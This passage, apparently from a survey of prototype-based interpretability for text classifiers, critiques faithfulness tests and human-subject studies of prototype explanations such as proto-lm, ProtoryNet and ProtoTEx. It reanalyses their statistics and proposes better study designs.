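The paper says that the prototypes stayed the same in the first two examples, but its table shows that one changed for the professor. This may not be a fault, because if the new words moved the embedding towards a prototype for creative works, a faithful explanation should show that move, even though the label stayed the same. An explanation that never changes could hide a real change in the computation.

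In the third example, the altered entry describes a "street of North Wales", so a person might also take it for a place. The altered texts had an average similarity of 0.97 to the originals, as measured by an OpenAI embedding model, but a high similarity evidently doesn't guarantee the same meaning. The example shows that the encoder reacts to the altered words, but not why the original entry matched its prototypes. The training texts nearest to one of these prototypes describe a Russian footballer and a character in a soap opera, who have little in common with a medieval saint except being persons. Sourati and colleagues observed that their prototypes mostly followed the class labels, so a reader may learn little from a displayed case beyond the label itself.

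Three selected examples cannot establish how the encoder usually behaves. A systematic test could remove each word $w$ from a text and measure the change in similarity to prototype $i$:

$$\delta_i(w) = a_i(x) - a_i(x \setminus w)$$

If a display highlighted "slow" as the reason for a match, but removing "slow" hardly changed the similarity to the prototype, the highlight would be wrong. Van Aken and colleagues ran a similar test by masking highlighted words in medical notes, but they measured the effect on the predicted diagnoses, not on the similarity to a patient prototype.

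### Comparison with image prototypes

For images, researchers have tested the link between input and similarity more directly. Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark that changes a photograph's background and measures whether the similarity to a prototype changes. If it does, the model relies on something outside the region its heatmap highlights. They also cite a study by Kim and others in which people's judgements of similarity clearly differed from the model's. In one example, the model gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs that may look quite different to a person. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, also mention criticism of how ProtoPNet locates its prototypes in an image and evidence that compression artefacts can mislead it.

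Highlighted words can mislead in much the same way as misplaced heatmaps. A transformer mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so a model that highlights "good food" may be responding to a "not" six words earlier. One could adapt the background test to text by keeping the highlighted words, changing the others and recomputing the similarity. The faithfulness tests of Proto-Trex and proto-lm did not include this check. ProtoryNet reduces the problem by encoding each sentence separately, so words in other sentences cannot affect a match, but words within the sentence still influence one another.

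There is some evidence that people and text models judge similarity differently. In ProSeNet's crowd study, the model and the majority of participants often chose different matches. That study used short reviews and a recurrent encoder, so it does not show how well people agree with the similarities that transformers compute. Readers may also find a mismatch harder to notice in text, because two reviews usually have enough in common to suggest a reason for the match.

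In text, the nearest equivalent of compression artefacts is misspelling. Sourati and colleagues tested how misspellings affect predictions. Beyond their three examples, they did not test how word changes affect the choice of prototypes.

Studies of image classifiers have also found that training the same model again can produce different prototypes and inconsistent explanations. Friedrich et al. and Xie et al. report average accuracy over five runs, but they do not compare the displayed cases across runs in their faithfulness tests. Suppose two runs give a review the same label, one because it resembles a complaint about waiting and the other because it resembles a complaint about prices. Each explanation could be faithful to its own model, but a user who saw only one might take it for the only reason the data support.

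## Whether prototype explanations help people

An explanation can match a model's computation exactly without helping the person who reads it. Suppose a propaganda detector shows a news editor five earlier sentences with every verdict. Researchers could ask her whether those sentences resemble the new one, test whether she can predict the detector's verdicts (the model's simulatability), or measure whether she catches more propaganda with the detector's help. These tests can give different results. Five sentences about the same politician may look like excellent matches but give her no idea what the model decided. Even if she can predict every verdict, she may still accept the wrong ones.

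### Whether the matches look sensible

ProtoryNet's developers surveyed 111 people, of whom 42 described themselves as non-technical. The others held at least a master's degree and knew recurrent networks well. For each question, participants read a text and chose the most suitable prototype from the model's own match, two random prototypes and "none of the above". Both groups agreed with ProtoryNet's matches significantly more often than with ProSeNet's.

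The test is easy because the alternatives are random. If the input sentence is a complaint about a slow waiter, a prototype about slow service will look like a better match than random ones about steak and parking, even if the encoder matched the two sentences because of their length.

The survey also showed wrong predictions and asked which prototype had caused each error. Technical participants did better with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet, but the difference was not significant for the other participants. The developers settled the correct answers by discussion, without changing the inputs to see how the model reacted, so the task tests whether participants find the same match odd as the developers did. One question used the garage review that ProSeNet had wrongly labelled positive. Multiplying the printed similarities by the weights gives 0.57 for the positive label and 0.86 for the negative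 one, so the three displayed prototypes do not account for the error. Either prototypes left out of the question decided the label, or the question contains a misprint.

ProSeNet's crowd study, the cardiologists' check of its heartbeats and the doctors' ratings of ProtoPatient also concern how sensible the matches look. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* calls ProtoLens's explanations more intuitive and user-friendly, but its main text supports this with sample prototypes and two worked film reviews, not ratings. Annotators marked phrases in ProtoSiTex's hotel reviews, but those marks are not ratings of its explanations.

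### Predicting proto-lm's decisions

Xie and colleagues measured simulatability, or how often people's answers matched the model's decision, on film-review sentences (SST-2) and question-sentence pairs (QNLI). Three crowd workers judged 50 examples from each dataset. The prototype explanation consisted of the five most similar training texts. The other methods highlight important words. LIME, for instance, does this by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input.

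| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Five random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Five most similar prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

Three workers judging each of 50 examples give 150 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between prototypes and LIME on SST-2 would be about 3.7 percentage points. The lead of 2.7 points is smaller than that, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +10. Three of the ten percentages in the table don't match any whole number of answers out of 150, but all ten match a whole number out of 300. With 300 answers, the standard error would be 2.6 points, still too large to establish a lead.

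The workers also answered different questions. On the published form for prototypes, they had to say what the model decided, while on the form for LIME and the other highlighting methods, they had to say which sentiment the review expresses. The two answers are usually the same because the best models are about 97% accurate on SST-2, but only the first question tests whether people can predict the model's decision.

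With random prototypes, the workers matched the model in only 42.3% of cases, even though the model was so accurate that anyone who ignored the explanation and just read the review should have matched it most of the time. The labels on the forms may explain this. Below each displayed review, the forms print its label, for example "The sentiment of this review was: positive". Workers read on the published form with random prototypes, which comes from a related test of their accuracy, that the model had decided by matching the review with reviews it treats as similar. The form shows three negative and two positive reviews next to a review that praises a "superb performance". A worker who trusted the instructions and counted labels would answer "negative".

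Going by the majority label of random prototypes gives the model's answer half the time on average, since both classes have equally many prototypes. If each of the 50 reviews had one random set of prototypes and all three workers followed the majority label, the score would vary as much as the percentage of heads in 50 coin tosses, with a standard error of 7.1 points. Neither the 42.3% score nor the 48.7% on QNLI would then be unusual.

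The same habit could explain the good result for real prototypes. In the published example, all five matched reviews are positive, so a worker could give the model's answer without reading any of them. Random prototypes are a poor baseline because they mislead people who would otherwise do well. Xie and colleagues included a condition without explanations but left it out of their table comparing the methods.

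They also report that workers agreed with the true labels slightly less often when they saw the model's decision as well as the prototypes. They attribute this to workers copying the model's mistakes, but the models make so few mistakes that copying them could affect only about two or three of 50 examples.

### Tests that do not give the answer away

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests in which the explanation does not reveal the answer. They compared five explanation methods on sentences from film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 trained undergraduates.

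For the prototype method, they built a classifier in which only the most similar prototype of each class counts:

$$z_c = \max_{\mathbf{p} \in P_c} \exp(-\|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{p}\|_2^2)$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of prototypes for class $c$, with 40 per class for the film reviews. One displayed case therefore accounts for the whole score of the predicted class, whereas five of proto-lm's 1,000 cases would not. The explanation also lists up to six words whose removal most changes the match with that prototype. On film reviews the classifier was 80.6% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the same network without prototypes.

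In the forward test, participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predict its output for new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants see an input and the model's prediction, then predict the model's output for an edited version of that input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

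Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which prevented people from succeeding by guessing the true label. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction. Participants had to answer every question, so a method could not score well by covering only the easy cases.

The table shows the change in accuracy after the explanations, in percentage points, with half the width of the 95% interval. Before the explanations, accuracy averaged 69.7% in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. Anchor looks for a few words that nearly guarantee the prediction, and the decision-boundary method shows edits that would reverse it. The last row combines all four methods.

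| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

The 9.5-point gain for prototypes is the only significant result in this table (p = 0.032). Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them beside the input, since participants in the forward test had to answer from memory. However, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no method works. Participants' scores also rose with all five methods in the counterfactual test, by 6 points on average. Some of that may be due to practice, because participants answered the same questions twice and no group repeated them without explanations.

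One successful example was the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model labelled positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the mention of a funny moment. The explanation included a prototype in which a film was described as not great but perfectly acceptable, and "but" and "funny" were marked as important. Five of six answers from participants with the prototype or LIME explanation were correct, up from three of six before. In a second example, the edit turned "rich with human events" into "vibrant with devoid events", which changed the prediction to negative. The prototype contained praise for a first-time director and no words were marked, so participants had no indication that the edit mattered.

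Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. On the income data, prototypes had the lowest average of the five methods (4.2) and LIME the highest (5.4). Higher ratings did not predict more correct answers. For text, accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points when the rating rose from 4 to 5. This weakens conclusions from surveys that ask only whether an explanation seems clear or convincing.

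### Recognising propaganda with ProtoTEx

Das and colleagues tested whether showing people cases helps them decide. They chose 20 sentences, half propaganda and half harmless, and the model had misclassified half of each. Crowd workers in the United States read definitions of four kinds of propaganda and then judged whether a sentence contained any. The researchers told them that the model was wrong half the time. They collected 540 responses across their two user studies but do not say how many people took part.

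Without help, participants were right in 59% of cases. With five random training sentences, accuracy fell to 44%. The other groups saw the five sentences that ProtoTEx gives as its explanation, either alone or with the model's prediction. Das and colleagues later selected from the responses to imitate models of different accuracy. They used only responses to sentences ProtoTEx had classified correctly to imitate a model that is always right, and only responses to sentences it had misclassified to imitate one that is always wrong.

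When the model was always wrong, people were right in 38% of cases when they saw only the sentences and in 26% when they also saw the prediction. At 50% model accuracy, they did better than with random sentences but worse than with no help. People who saw both the sentences and the prediction were right in 67% of cases at 75% model accuracy, and in 84% when the model was always right.

When people could see the model's prediction, they agreed with 84% of the correct predictions. When the prediction was wrong, they gave the right answer only 26% of the time. In the other 74% of cases they either followed the model or said they had no idea. The explanations did little to help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones, even though the instructions had warned them to expect errors. Some would have made the same mistakes without the model, since sentences that mislead it may also mislead people.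 The 59% baseline doesn't show how many, because it covers all 20 sentences together.

For a model with accuracy $a$, these two figures imply a human accuracy of about

$$h(a) = 0.84\,a + 0.26\,(1-a)$$

When the model's accuracy $a$ is 75%, the formula predicts that people using the model will be right 69.5% of the time, close to the measured 67%. By the same formula, they would beat their unaided 59% only if $a$ is above 57%, and beat the model alone only if $a$ is below 62%. Between those values they would do both, but by about one point at most. ProtoTEx's published F1 scores imply an accuracy of roughly 79% on its test data. At that level, people would gain from using the system, but they would do better still by accepting every prediction.

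Even this gain may not come from the prototypes, because no group saw the prediction without the displayed sentences. The group that saw only the sentences also improved when the model was always right, so the sentences can convey something useful. The study did not measure how much they help a reader who already has the prediction.

In the second study, participants had to predict the model's decision from the displayed sentences. They were right in 50% of cases with real explanations and in 43.3% with random sentences. But 23.3% of those with random sentences said they could not tell, compared with 8% of those with real explanations. Among those who did answer, 54% were right with real explanations and 56% with random sentences. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to answer without making their answers more accurate.

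Participants predicted 57% of ProtoTEx's correct decisions and 43% of its wrong ones. They would be expected to score about the same if they ignored the explanation and judged the sentence themselves, because unaided people were right in 59% of cases and wrong or undecided in 41%. Workers in the proto-lm study could infer the model's decision from the labels of the displayed sentences, but these participants could not, because ProtoTEx shows mostly propaganda sentences whichever label it predicts.

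### What a sound study needs

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions for testing whether explanations improve decisions about text. The task should have a real application and realistic inputs, and people should find it laborious or difficult. The model has to be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it could work alone. Of the 53 datasets the paper examines, 17 were suitable for studying when people rely on a model. Only four of these also involved more than low risk and had no quality problems.

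Film-review sentences are a poor test of whether prototype explanations help people, for several reasons. One text shown in proto-lm's questionnaire reads, in full, "of masterpiece", which people can recognise as praise without a model's help. Propaganda detection is a better test because people found it difficult and the model was far from perfect.

To isolate the effect of an explanation, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues first had participants record a decision after seeing the model's prediction and confidence. Participants then saw the explanation and could change their answer. To measure reliance on the prediction itself, researchers need to collect the first answer before showing the prediction. They can then count how many wrong answers participants correct after seeing a right prediction, and how many right answers participants keep after seeing a wrong one. For ProtoTEx, this would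 have separated participants who copied the model's mistakes from those who made the same mistakes independently.

Their own experiments used confidentiality agreements. Participants with a background in administration or law had seven minutes to decide whether a claim was consistent with a contract. One group saw the three labelled training examples that had influenced the model most, according to an approximate influence function. Readers use these examples much as they would use prototypes, although they are not prototypes, because the model does not compare new inputs with them. The second column below shows how many points participants scored below the model's F1 score.

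| Help in addition to prediction, confidence and feedback | Points below the model | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Highlighted words | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Influential training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

The training examples made almost no difference to overall performance. They may have made people less likely to catch the model's errors, with 26.9% caught without examples and 15.4% with them. But those figures would fit 7 and 4 answers out of 26, so the difference could be only three answers. With or without explanations, people working with the model did about ten points worse than the model alone.

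A follow-up showed that errors in the labels can distort such results. One of the researchers rechecked 29 answers to claims that the model had supposedly misclassified, and changed the label treated as correct in 11 cases. The participants' F1 score on those 29 answers rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The model had also supposedly misclassified half of the sentences in the ProtoTEx study. If some of those sentences were mislabeled, participants who seemed to repeat the model's errors may have been right.

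A test of a prototype classifier would need one more control, which none of these studies had: displayed cases with the same labels as the nearest ones but otherwise random. If people did equally well with both, they would be using the labels and not the resemblance. The number of decisions needed in each group depends on the accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the study should be able to tell apart. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, it is

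$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Each group would need about 350 independent decisions to detect a rise from 60% to 70%, and about 1,470 to detect a rise from 60% to 65%. The decisions should also cover many different texts. Twenty sentences are too few, however many people judge them, because a few unusual ones could determine the result.
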